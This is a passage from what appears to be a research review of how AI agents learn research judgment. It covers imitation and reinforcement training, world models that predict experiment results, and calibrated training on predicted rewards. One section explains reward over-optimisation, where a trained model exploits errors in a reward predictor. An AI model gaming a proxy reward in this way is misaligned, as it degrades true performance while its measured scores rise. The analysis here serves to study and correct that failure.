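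Much of that gain may come from imitating stronger models. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of each stage on another model of the same size.

| Training | Medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite |
|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 37.9% |
| Imitation of general coding work | 47.0% |
| Imitation of machine-learning work as well | 62.1% |
| Both, then GRPO on real runs | 56.1% |
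| Both, then Du and colleagues' own method on real runs | 72.7% |

Imitation accounts for more than two thirds of the total improvement. Reinforcement from real runs added 10.6 points with one method and subtracted 6 with the other. On 22 competitions, these differences amount to about two competitions and one competition respectively, so their exact size is uncertain. Each time an experiment finishes, Du and colleagues' method rewards all the decisions since the previous result, without waiting for the end of a long attempt. It gives the highest reward for a gold-medal score. Group-relative training can also do well on such tasks with some changes. *AceGRPO* (2026) lets a model practise from the intermediate stages of earlier attempts, concentrating on those it can learn most from, and reaches a medal rate of 51.52%.

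The lessons seem to carry over better to new tasks that resemble the training tasks. Yu and colleagues trained models on 80 small synthetic tasks, with a reward that combined the outcome of each run with a score for individual diagnostic steps. They tested the models on 25 tasks built from the same templates with new data, and on 10 with new data sources or new things to predict. Their larger model's success rate rose from 35.6% to 69.2% on the similar tasks and from 31% to 48% on the less familiar ones. The reinforcement learning stage alone added 24.8 percentage points on the similar tasks but only 7 on the others.

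Du and colleagues also tried tasks less like Kaggle competitions. In one, the model had to improve a program that uses a small, fixed language model to solve competition maths problems. On problems from other years, the trained model's program solved 43.7%, compared with 23.3% for the untrained model's program and 38.1% after imitation alone. In another test, the models had to improve single components of research programs in 12 fields, and the trained model beat the untrained one in ten. On a set of ten scientific tasks, the trained model surpassed published results on five and the untrained model on none, but the trained model's imitation data had included similar tasks from other papers.

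These results suggest that the models learned a skill that carries over, but it may not be research judgment. In all of these tests on new tasks, the model that decided what to try also wrote the code, so it may just have become a better programmer. *Frontis-MA1* acknowledges that its system is better at optimising solutions than at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

Training only the proposer would separate the two skills. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) does this by freezing the coder. The proposer's reward is +1 if its idea improves the score, 0 if the idea doesn't or the code fails, and −1 if the idea is in the wrong format. Si and colleagues also trained only the proposer, but they gave it a single prompt for each problem and did not test it on other problems or check whether its ideas help larger models. A proposer could do well in that kind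 of training by suggesting the same two changes for every problem.

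## Tests of whether past results help predict new ones

Predicting the results of experiments tests judgment more directly than running an agent does, because the predictor doesn't have to write code. A researcher who has learned from experience should be better than a newcomer at ranking experiments nobody has tried. To test a language model this way, researchers describe experiments whose results it has not seen, ask for predictions with and without a record of earlier results, and compare both sets of predictions with the actual results. Any difference in accuracy must come from the record or from chance. The test covers only part of research judgment, since the predictor doesn't have to think of an experiment or decide whether the problem is worth solving.

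### What a research world model predicts

The research world model introduced earlier is a predictor of this kind. Wang and colleagues' version takes the setting, the proposed change and any past records, and predicts the median gain over repeated runs of the experiment.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 5 with no records of past experiments, with records from the same setting (in-environment prediction), and with records only from other settings (cross-environment prediction). The in-environment test shows whether experience helps the model predict more experiments of the same kind, and the cross-environment test shows whether it helps in a different setting.

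### Predictions without any records

Language models can predict which program will perform better more accurately than chance, using what they know from training. For *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 18,438 pairs of programs that agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. Given a report on the data, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was worse at ranking longer lists, with a rank correlation of about 0.23.

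Newer models are better at predicting experimental results. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to predict the effects of 269 ideas on eight small tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results ($R^2 = 0.49$). Under simple statistical assumptions, always running its top-ranked idea would capture $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, of the best idea's advantage over an average one. The figure for the weakest model, Kimi K3, was 36%.

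Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of about 1.2 standard deviations on average, a slope of 0.61. Some underestimation is expected, because a forecaster with incomplete information should make cautious predictions. If the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the slope would equal $R^2$, which here is 0.49, so Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too extreme.

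### Records from the same setting

The 2,653 records in Wang and colleagues' study took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours to produce, which would cost about $500,000 at $3 an hour. They come from nine settings. Six train a small language model from scratch, two train an existing model further, and one makes a model run faster. Five of the nine had enough records for an in-environment test. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains.

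| Setting | Past records | Claude, no records | Nearest neighbours, with records | Claude, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small OLMo3 model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model maths | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

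The records raised Claude's average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. They helped in every setting, including coding, which had only 34 records.

The nearest-neighbour method is a much simpler predictor, related to methods long used in automated tuning. It finds the past changes whose descriptions most resemble the new one and predicts their median gain. In the OLMo3 setting it reached 0.78, well above Claude without records. This suggests that many of the new changes closely resembled old ones, and that part of the benefit of having records came from looking up similar cases. Claude with records still did better than the nearest-neighbour method in all five settings, so it got more from the records than a lookup could.

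Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models in the OLMo3 setting. The models' correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records ranked the experiments slightly better than the strongest model without them. More reasoning helped much less than records did. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 even at the lowest level. This is strong evidence that the records contained information the models lacked, although it comes from one setting with several hundred closely related experiments.

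### Records from other settings

For the cross-environment test, Wang and colleagues used five small language models with 100 to 190 million weights. They took each in turn as the target and gave Claude 244 records from the other four. They removed the 71 test changes and their near-duplicates from those records so that Claude could not look up how the same change had done elsewhere.

| Target | Claude, no records | Nearest neighbours, with records | Claude, with records | 95% interval for Claude's improvement |
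|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.83 | +0.02 to +0.28 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.78 | −0.07 to +0.18 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.00 to +0.17 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.05 to +0.24 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | −0.17 | 0.71 | +0.04 to +0.27 |

The average rose from 0.628 to 0.729, less than half the improvement from records in the same setting. Results improved for all five targets, but the intervals for two of the improvements include zero.

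Claude ranked experiments less accurately for Marin than for any other target, both with and without records, and the records did not help it pick the best few. Noise is unlikely to explain these results, because repeated runs of the reference recipe varied less for Marin than for any other target. However, Claude's top picks for Marin were already good without records, so there was little room for records to improve them.

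These results are good evidence that experience can carry over between similar problems. But all five targets involve training a small language model from scratch and use the same ten-part score. Wang and colleagues did not test whether records from such training help predict the results of reinforcement learning or of experiments on much larger models.

### Why the reference recipe matters

The negative correlation for Nanochat means that the nearest-neighbour method tended to rank its experiments in the wrong order. In the Muon experiment described earlier, for example, the method predicted that a new variant of Muon would help because similar changes had mostly helped in the other settings, but Nanochat's reference recipe already used Muon.

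A gain always compares two recipes. If $L(x)$ is the model's error with optimizer $x$, then replacing an older optimizer with the variant gives

$$g_{\text{source}} = L(\text{older}) - L(\text{variant}),$$

while the same change on Nanochat gives

$$g_{\text{target}} = L(\text{Muon}) - L(\text{variant}).$$

The first gain includes the benefit of switching to Muon, which Nanochat already used. A method that predicts the second gain from the first will overestimate it by $L(\text{older}) - L(\text{Muon})$, even if the two settings are otherwise identical.

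Even when a record includes the reference recipe, the predictor has to check whether the new setting differs in a way that matters. Claude predicted the loss almost exactly without any records, presumably because it knew enough about optimizers to see that the usual benefit wasn't available. With records from the other settings, its correlation on Nanochat rose to 0.71, while the nearest-neighbour method predicted poorly from the same records.

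The problem would also arise within a single long project. A real team adopts the changes that work, so its reference recipe keeps changing and its older records gradually become less relevant. For example, an agent that adopted Muon in March could be misled in June by its records from February. Wang and colleagues' study did not test this, since every experiment in a setting started from the same reference recipe.

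### Choosing which experiments to run

A better ranking is useful only if it leads to better choices. Wang and colleagues had each predictor select three experiments from groups of 16 and measured its regret, the difference between the best gain in the group and the best gain among the three:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{\text{all 16}} g - \max_{\text{chosen 3}} g.$$

Across the five cross-environment targets, random selection had an average regret of 0.0111 bits per byte. Claude reduced this to 0.0025 without records and 0.0012 with records from the other settings. The records halved the remaining regret, but most of the improvement over random selection came from what Claude already knew. The 0.0013 improvement from the records is small compared with the run-to-run noise, which had a standard deviation of about 0.005 for most targets. Scoring all 16 experiments cost about $6.30, or 5% of the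 cost of running a typical one.

They then simulated a longer project on the OLMo3 model. In each of eight rounds, the predictor received 16 new candidates and chose three to run, for a total of 24 runs. After each round, it also received the results of the runs it had chosen. Starting with 244 records from the same setting raised the best gain it found by 15.8%, and starting with 244 from other settings raised it by 11.6%. The candidates came from a fixed pool of experiments with known results, so no agent had to come up with new ideas.

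However, at this setting's average of 17.9 GPU-hours per experiment, the 244 starting records would have taken about 4,400 GPU-hours to produce, ten times as much as the 24 experiments the predictor then chose. Collecting that many records for one short search would make no sense. They are worthwhile if a laboratory has them anyway or can use them across many projects, so the cross-environment result matters more for how much compute it takes to learn from experience.

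*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) tested prediction in a working agent on 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model compared them in pairs, with the scores of earlier programs in its context. The agent ran only the winner. Its average score after 24 hours was 0.711, compared with 0.684 for the unguided agent, and it reached 0.684 in about 15 hours. Running all 15 candidates at every step and keeping the best, without counting the extra time, would have given 0.748, so prediction achieved about 40% of the possible improvement.

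In separate tests on past runs, the model chose better when it could see more earlier results. Foster and colleagues did not run the full agent without that history, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up came from having it. They also let the predictor run short pilot experiments. With five minutes for these, it chose correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 65% to 67% for leading models that only read the candidates. This suggests that a small experiment can settle questions that are hard to answer by reading code.

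### Learning results into the weights

The predictors so far have read past results in their context, which limits how many results they can use and means they have to reread them for every prediction. Training a predictor on the results avoids both problems, which matters if an agent will use the predictor thousands of times to choose experiments or supply a training reward.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, trained a model with 9 billion weights on 5,000 of the program pairs that Zheng and colleagues had collected. Its accuracy on other pairs rose from 54.5% to 79.4%. Some of those pairs included programs it had seen in training, but its accuracy was still 71.5% when both programs were new. But all 26 tasks appeared in its training, so it may have learned which methods work on each task without learning much that would help on a new one.

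Lee and colleagues argue that a predictor should choose between programs directly, without first imagining how each would run. They prove that an imagined run can't improve on the best possible choice from the code and task description, because it is produced from those inputs and adds no information to them. But a real model may fall short of that best choice, and working through the likely steps could help it get closer, so the proof doesn't show which approach works better in practice.

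When the predictor replaced most real runs in an existing agent, the average time per task fell from 3,164 seconds to 725, with almost no change in the average score. A predictor with only 56% accuracy saved about as much time but lowered the score from 0.600 to 0.499. Each version ran only once per task, so the scores are uncertain, but using a poor predictor to guide the search could plausibly cause such a drop.

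A predictor can also learn from published results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It picked the better method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Leaderboards mostly contain methods that someone thought worth publishing, so the result may not hold for an agent's rougher ideas. An earlier system, described in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), was right 63.6% of the time on a set of 35 ideas that recruited researchers had carried out.

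### Learning from failed runs

Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) used far more of the agents' own experience in *MLE-World*. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on 497,056 programs that agents had written and run for 17 past Kaggle competitions. The model reads a program, a summary of the data, the list of installed software and the time limit. It then predicts what the program would print, including the error message if it crashes or the validation score if it finishes.

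About 59% of the training programs had crashed or run out of time. Ko and colleagues kept them because a predictor trained only on successful runs would be least accurate on faulty programs, where the agent most needs a warning. A predicted error message also shows the agent what to fix before a real run. On 1,700 new programs for the same competitions, the predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. The best of the much larger models they tried without such training reached 41.1%.

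The agent uses these predictions to compare four candidate programs at each step. The simplest method chooses the one with the best predicted score. Another adds a bonus for uncertainty and chooses the program with the highest

$$v + \beta u,$$

where $v$ is the predicted improvement, $u$ is the predictor's uncertainty about how the run will end, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. This gives the agent a chance to try programs that the predictor may have underrated.

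If the prediction for the chosen program has high confidence, the agent can use the predicted output instead of running the program. The agent always runs a program predicted to set a new best score, and never runs one predicted to exceed the time limit.

Without predictions, the agent's final entries beat an average of 45.4% of the human entries in the competitions. With predictions but no skipped runs, Ko and colleagues' five methods averaged between 47.1% and 52.1%. Skipping runs cut the time spent on real runs by 30% to 40%, and the averages were between 48.3% and 55.4%. The agent made only three attempts per competition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

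Most of the model's benefit came from avoiding programs that would fail. In 153 situations taken from earlier searches, a random choice among four candidates beat 10.9% of human entries on average. Choosing at random among those the model expected to work raised this to 16.4%. Choosing the one with the best predicted score added only 0.7 points, within the margin of error, so there is little evidence that the model could tell which working program was better.

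Ko and colleagues also tested the model on 300 programs from three competitions that were not in its training data. Its predictions matched the real output 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the best untrained model. Most of these programs failed, so the result is mainly evidence that the model can recognise familiar bugs in unfamiliar tasks.

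## Training on predicted results with a few real checks

A research world model can help an agent choose which experiment to run, and its predictions can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The proposer writes thousands of ideas, the research world model predicts the result of each, and training changes the proposer's weights as if the predictions were measurements. The researchers run real experiments, called calibration runs, on a small share of the ideas and use the results to correct later predictions. This method costs far less than running every idea, which could cost over $16 million for one proposer, according to the estimate in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*.

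### Why the predictor needs checking

If the predictor overrates a change to the optimizer, ideas that include the change get a positive advantage, so the proposer suggests it more often. Without real runs, nothing in the training shows that the change doesn't work. Random errors matter less because they raise some rewards and lower others. An error that raises every reward in a group by the same amount does no harm, since each advantage compares an idea's reward with the group's average.

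Chatbot training has the same problem. Developers often reward a chatbot with the output of a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts which answers they will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a model with 6 billion weights play the part of the human judges, so that they could measure the "true" score of any answer. They trained other models, most of them much smaller, to predict its preferences, and then trained a chatbot on those predictions. The predicted score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the true score roughly followed

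$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ measures how far training has moved the chatbot from its original behaviour, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. As $d$ grows, the second term eventually outweighs the first.

Ordinary noise accounts for part of the gap between predicted and true scores. If the prediction errors are independent of the true gains, and both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, then an idea with a predicted gain of $\hat g$ has an expected true gain of

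$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \hat g] = \hat g\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(g)}{\operatorname{Var}(g) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

When the errors vary as much as the true gains, an idea with a predicted gain of 2 will gain only 1 on average. But a higher prediction still means a higher expected gain, so this kind of noise can't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the chatbot may learn to keep making its answers longer even after the extra length stops helping.

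The usual remedy is to collect new judgments of the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds. Over-optimisation decreased, and keeping all the earlier data worked best, but the gains diminished after the third round and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The formula above would predict diminishing returns. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the training into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the true score, so going from one round to three helps as much as going from three to nine.

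The number of real judgments also limits how much a model can gain from training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with $M$ comparisons the largest possible gain grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 would raise that limit by roughly 40%. But the proof assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another. A research world model that can generalise from one experiment to similar ones, and has already learned a lot about machine learning, might need less real data than the proof suggests.

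### World Model RL

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, used a method they call World Model RL to train agents that write complete programs for Kaggle competitions. The agents are two versions of Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights. The model that predicts results is a copy of the agent's own model, kept as it was before training, so the agent can't be learning from a stronger model's knowledge.

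The predictor reads the task and the program, and makes eight checks for problems such as missing files, incompatible data and excessive running time. Another component combines the results of these checks into a score. In one example, a program used the literal text "DATA_DIR" as a folder name instead of looking up where the data was. The predictor identified the line that would fail and wrote the error message, which the agent could use to fix the program.

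Yang and colleagues divide the predicted score $\hat r$ of an attempt into three parts:

$$\hat r = r + b + \xi.$$

Here $r$ is the true score, $b$ is the bias and $\xi$ is the noise. The bias is the error that would remain after averaging many predictions for the same attempt, while the noise averages out to zero. A proof under standard assumptions shows that training on uncorrected predictions may leave the agent short of the best possible score by an amount that depends on the bias. Longer training and smaller updates will not remove this shortfall, though smaller updates do reduce the effect of noise.

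To correct both errors, they run about one group of attempts in ten for real and compare the true scores with the predicted ones. They remove bias by fitting a function $f$ that converts predicted scores into true ones as accurately as possible:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_j \left(f(\hat r_j) - r_j\right)^2,$$

where $f$ must never decrease as the predicted score rises. If attempts with a predicted score of 0.8 really average 0.5, then $\hat f(0.8)$ will be about 0.5. The training program fits the function once it has 200 pairs of scores and refits it after every 64 new ones, because the errors change as the agent does.

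To reduce the effect of noise, they give the real results more weight. If $g_E$ is the sum of the weight updates suggested by the groups with real results, $g_{WM}$ is the sum for the groups with only predictions, and $n_E$ and $n_{WM}$ are the numbers of groups, then the combined update is

$$\hat g = \frac{\rho\, g_E + g_{WM}}{\rho\, n_E + n_{WM}}.$$

The weight $\rho$ increases when the corrected predictions become less accurate, but it stays between 1 and 4. Yang and colleagues say training will fall back on the real results if the predictor becomes unreliable, but the upper limit makes this only partly true. With one real group out of eight, the real results get at most 4/11, or 36%, of the total weight.

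The agents trained on 45 competitions and were tested on 14 held-out ones from the same collection, MLE-Dojo, and on 60 other Kaggle tasks from the DSBench benchmark. The scores are leaderboard percentiles, averaged across task categories.

| Agent and training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | – | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| 4B, all real runs | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| 4B, uncorrected predictions | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
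| 4B, World Model RL | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| 9B, before training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| 9B, all real runs | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| 9B, uncorrected predictions | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 9B, World Model RL | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

World Model RL used about a third of the GPU-hours of training entirely on real runs and had higher averages, although it did slightly worse on a few categories. The differences are only 1 to 3 points and are reported without margins of error, and it would be surprising if partly predicted rewards worked better than real ones. The safer conclusion is that the method does about as well with much less computing.

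When Yang and colleagues mixed real and predicted scores without the corrections, both agents averaged lower on both benchmarks than with only real runs. Removing bias helped more than changing the weights, and doing both helped most.

This is good evidence that predictions can replace most real runs, but it shows little about research judgment. The agent wrote its own code, and only one of the predictor's eight checks is about the quality of the solution. The other seven are about whether the program will run in time and produce a valid entry.

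The correction for bias also cannot reverse the order of two attempts, because $\hat f$ never decreases. If the predictor consistently scores a worse kind of program above a better one, the correction can shrink the difference between their scores but can't put the better one ahead. The proof that the bias disappears with more training assumes that the predictor makes no such errors. Fixing them requires changing the information the predictor uses.

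### Calibration with the top-rated ideas

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* does this by adding the results of calibration runs to the predictor's records. Its method, LM2LM, also separates choosing an experiment from writing the code. The proposer is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The predictor is GPT-6-sol, a stronger general-purpose model from OpenAI. It reads the records in its context, and its weights stay fixed. A third model, GPT-6-astra, writes the code for every proposer in the study.

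Each task is to improve the recipe for training a small language model from scratch, with the model size, training data and training budget fixed. The researchers used 40 tasks for training and held out 10 for testing. The tasks cover eight families of models. Four are autoregressive models, which predict the next piece of text, and four are diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden pieces of text. The held-out tasks use different model sizes or training budgets from the training tasks.

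The predictor started with 100 real records. Over 96 training steps, the proposer wrote about 24,600 ideas. After steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers ran 31, 38 and 31 of the current proposer's top-rated ideas and gave the predictor the results. The whole process used 200 real runs, about one for every 120 ideas.

The predicted gain $\hat g$ becomes a reward of

$$r = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\hat g}{\tau}, -6, 6\right),$$

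where $\tau$ reflects the run-to-run noise on that task and the spread of the predictions. The division makes different tasks comparable, and clipping to between −6 and 6 prevents a few extreme predictions from dominating. Ideas of a kind that is rare within their group get a small bonus, and repeated ideas rank below all new ones, which should help prevent the diversity collapse that Si and colleagues saw.

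Running the top-rated ideas makes sense because training will make them more common, so errors in their scores do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about chatbots, with a theoretical analysis that traces over-optimisation to reward models that can't tell excellent answers from very good ones. Ko and colleagues instead mostly run programs whose predictions have low confidence, but they use predictions to guide a search and do not train the proposer on them. A confident mistake is more dangerous in training because the proposer will keep exploiting it.

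For example, one change to NanoChat's recipe altered the amount of text the model processes before each weight update. The original records contained no example of this change, and the predictor gave it a reward of about +0.7 to +1.25, when its real reward was about −1.46. In the first calibration, the researchers ran seven ideas that included the change, and five made the model worse. The predictor then gave it −1.66. The share of NanoChat ideas that included the change kept rising to a peak of 45%, then fell to 8% by step 64. With a predictor that never received new results, the share reached 79% by the same step.

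### What happens without calibration

To see how quickly predictions become unreliable, the researchers extended training to 128 steps and compared LM2LM with a version whose predictor kept only the original 100 records. They ran both proposers' ideas on the held-out autoregressive tasks and checked how often the predictor had correctly ranked two ideas for the same task.

With the fixed records, accuracy fell from 0.72 at step 16 to 0.37 at step 128, which is worse than guessing. By then, 55% of the ideas that the predictor rated above their group's average were really below it, up from 18% at step 16, so training was making the proposer worse more often than better. With calibration, accuracy stayed between 0.61 and 0.69.

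The predictor was the same model throughout, but the proposer had moved towards ideas that the original records did not cover. The researchers scored the same ideas with both sets of records and confirmed that the new ones improved the predictions. At step 128, GPT-6-sol ranked LM2LM's ideas with an accuracy of 0.44 using the original records and 0.61 using the updated ones.

Calibration had a smaller effect on the quality of the ideas at step 96. LM2LM's ideas for the autoregressive tasks had an average gain of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte. A version that started with 200 records and never received more reached 14.76, so most of the improvement didn't depend on calibration. Calibration might help more in longer training, since the predictions with fixed records kept getting worse.

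A version that ran randomly chosen ideas in the three calibrations reached only 10.84. Much of that result comes from a single change to the way OLMo-3 models combine information from different parts of a text. The change improved one training task by 1.43%, and the predictor began to reward it on others. It then appeared in 53% of the ideas for held-out OLMo-3 tasks, where it made the models worse on average. One accurate record can therefore do a lot of harm if the predictor generalises too far from it. The average gain on those tasks was −6.37, compared with 7.39 for LM2LM. This gap is enough to account for the whole difference between the two versions, so another random selection might have done much better.

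### Results on held-out tasks

The researchers tested each proposer on 78 research states, each consisting of a held-out task and a few real results from earlier experiments on it. The proposer wrote four ideas per state, and the researchers ran all of them. The table gives average gains in thousandths of a bit per byte for autoregressive models and hundredths of a nat per token for diffusion models. Both are measures of prediction error.

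| Proposer | Autoregressive: average gain | Autoregressive: ideas that did harm | Diffusion: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 |
| Qwen with 300 records in context | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 records in context | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 |
| Qwen fine-tuned on 300 past ideas | −12.19 | 71.5% | −3.09 |
| Qwen fine-tuned on the 114 that worked | −22.95 | 66.5% | −3.72 |
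| Qwen trained with LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 |

LM2LM started with a model whose typical idea made results worse and trained it to an average gain well above GPT-6-sol's. Generating the data cost about $40,000 and the reinforcement learning another $16,000, or about $56,000 in total. Collecting 300 real records for a model to read in its context cost slightly more, about $60,000.

Fine-tuning directly on past ideas failed, even when the researchers kept only those that had worked. This training teaches the model to imitate the ideas, but a change that worked on one task may do harm on another, and a few hundred examples were apparently too few for the model to learn which changes suit which tasks. The comparison shows that the same records can be useful to a predictor and nearly useless as examples to copy. It leaves open whether predicted rewards are better than real ones, since nobody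 ran LM2LM's reinforcement learning with real results alone.

LM2LM's advantage over GPT-6-sol was uneven. It had the higher average gain in only 56.7% of the autoregressive states, and in 51.7% when GPT-6-sol had the 300 records. Most of its lead came from the Qwen3 family, where it gained 67.58 and GPT-6-sol gained 20.19. Without those 12 states, the average gains were 4.42 and 3.09. On NanoChat, LM2LM made the models slightly worse on average, and in all 17 states it did worse than GPT-6-sol with the records, although no proposer found much improvement there.

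### Evidence for cross-problem judgment

In a more demanding test, the researchers excluded the Qwen3 family, training a new proposer on the other families and removing every Qwen3 record from the predictor's context. On the held-out Qwen3 tasks, the new proposer's ideas had an average gain of 53.72, compared with 3.53 for the untrained proposer. GPT-6-sol reached 20.19 without records and 21.63 with records from the other families. Reading those records barely helped GPT-6-sol, but training on predictions based on such records helped the smaller model a lot.

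This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can learn cross-problem judgment from experiments. The test used new tasks, the same separate model wrote the code for every proposer, and the researchers measured the gains in real runs. Some evidence also suggests that the proposer learned when a change is appropriate. During LM2LM's main training, the share of ideas using an optimizer similar to Muon rose from 7% to 78% on OLMo-3 and fell to zero on NanoChat. Real runs supported both shifts. On the held-out tasks, 93% of the OLMo-3 ideas with that optimizer were improvements, and on NanoChat the untrained proposer's ideas with it did considerable harm.

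But the unseen family was fairly similar to the others. Qwen3 shares its training data and evaluation with OLMo-3 and Marin, and all the tasks involve training a small language model from scratch. The test covers only 12 states from two tasks, and GPT-6-sol also found its largest gains in this family. A proposer could do well by learning a few changes that suit most small models, which would be useful but much narrower than general research judgment. The held-out models had between 115 million and 486 million weights, so the results don't show whether the same ideas would help much larger ones.

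Some of the gains may also have come from GPT-6-sol's existing knowledge of machine learning rather than from the experiments, because GPT-6-sol supplied the rewards. The smaller model's ideas ended up better than GPT-6-sol's, but that could happen if GPT-6-sol is better at judging ideas than at generating them. The researchers could have tested this by having GPT-6-sol write many ideas and pick the best using its own predictions, with no training. World Model RL avoids the problem by using the same model as agent and predictor, but it doesn't separate judgment from coding.

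The LM2LM study also tests single decisions. Its proposer receives a task and a short history of results, then suggests what to try next from a defined set of recipe settings. It doesn't choose the problem or carry out a long project in which early experiments determine what it can learn later. A proposer that picks the idea with the highest expected gain might do poorly in such a project, because an experiment that doesn't improve results can still provide useful information.

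## Comparisons of agents with and without earlier experience

In a longer project, an agent makes many decisions, and each result can affect the next. To find out whether experience helps in such projects, researchers can run the same agent on the same task with and without it. The model's weights stay fixed in the comparisons below, so the experience consists of notes, files and past conversations. This experience clearly helps agents that continue with the same problem. On new problems, it mostly helps them start sooner and fail less often, and only some models get better results.

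### Memory within one problem

Many automated discovery systems already keep a record of their attempts at a problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), for example, keeps an archive of programs and their scores. At each step, it gives a language model one program to improve and several others as inspiration. The model proposes a change, an automatic test scores the new program, and the program joins the archive. AlphaEvolve favours high-scoring programs but keeps some variety in the archive, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

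AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, from 1969. To see how much its archive of earlier programs contributed, Novikov and colleagues also ran a version that gave the model the same starting program every time. This version did clearly worse on both kinds of problem they tried.

AIDE, the program that prompted Claude in the Kaggle comparison described earlier, uses a fixed rule to decide what to do next (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *AIDE*). It first collects a few different solutions, then tries to repair any that crashed, and otherwise usually improves the best one. The model also sees a summary of earlier attempts and their scores. But AIDE starts each competition with an empty tree of solutions and its rule never changes, so it doesn't get better at choosing experiments from one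 competition to the next.

A high final score from such a system is weak evidence of learned judgment, because making many attempts and keeping the best one also raises the score. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, ten attempts have about a 10% chance and 500 attempts have a 99% chance, even if the model remembers nothing.

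In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's maths problems, with $20 of language-model use per method and problem. One method repeatedly asked the model for a new program, with no memory of earlier attempts. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of the nine problems. Another showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run, without favouring the best, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so these counts are uncertain. How people set up a problem could matter more than the search method. On one problem, a better mathematical formulation improved the results of all three methods by more than search had achieved with the old formulation.

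Other results are more favourable to complex systems. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that these simple methods did worse than AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on the three kinds of problem it examined. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the full system beat AlphaEvolve's score at fitting 32 circles into a square, but a version that never showed the model its earlier solutions did not. So an archive probably helps on some problems, but measuring how much requires comparing agents that differ only in their experience.

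### Erasing experience halfway through a task

In the test described earlier, Li and colleagues compared two copies of an agent that continued from the same solution, one of which had lost its notes and history. Their full evaluation covered seven models and 36 tasks, such as training a model, speeding up a program or solving a puzzle. Each task starts with a working but poor solution and has a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how the agent's solution compares with the starting one and an expert's.

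The erasure test used 32 of the tasks. Li and colleagues compared only the first new version that each copy produced, because the copy without experience could relearn what it had lost by running more experiments.

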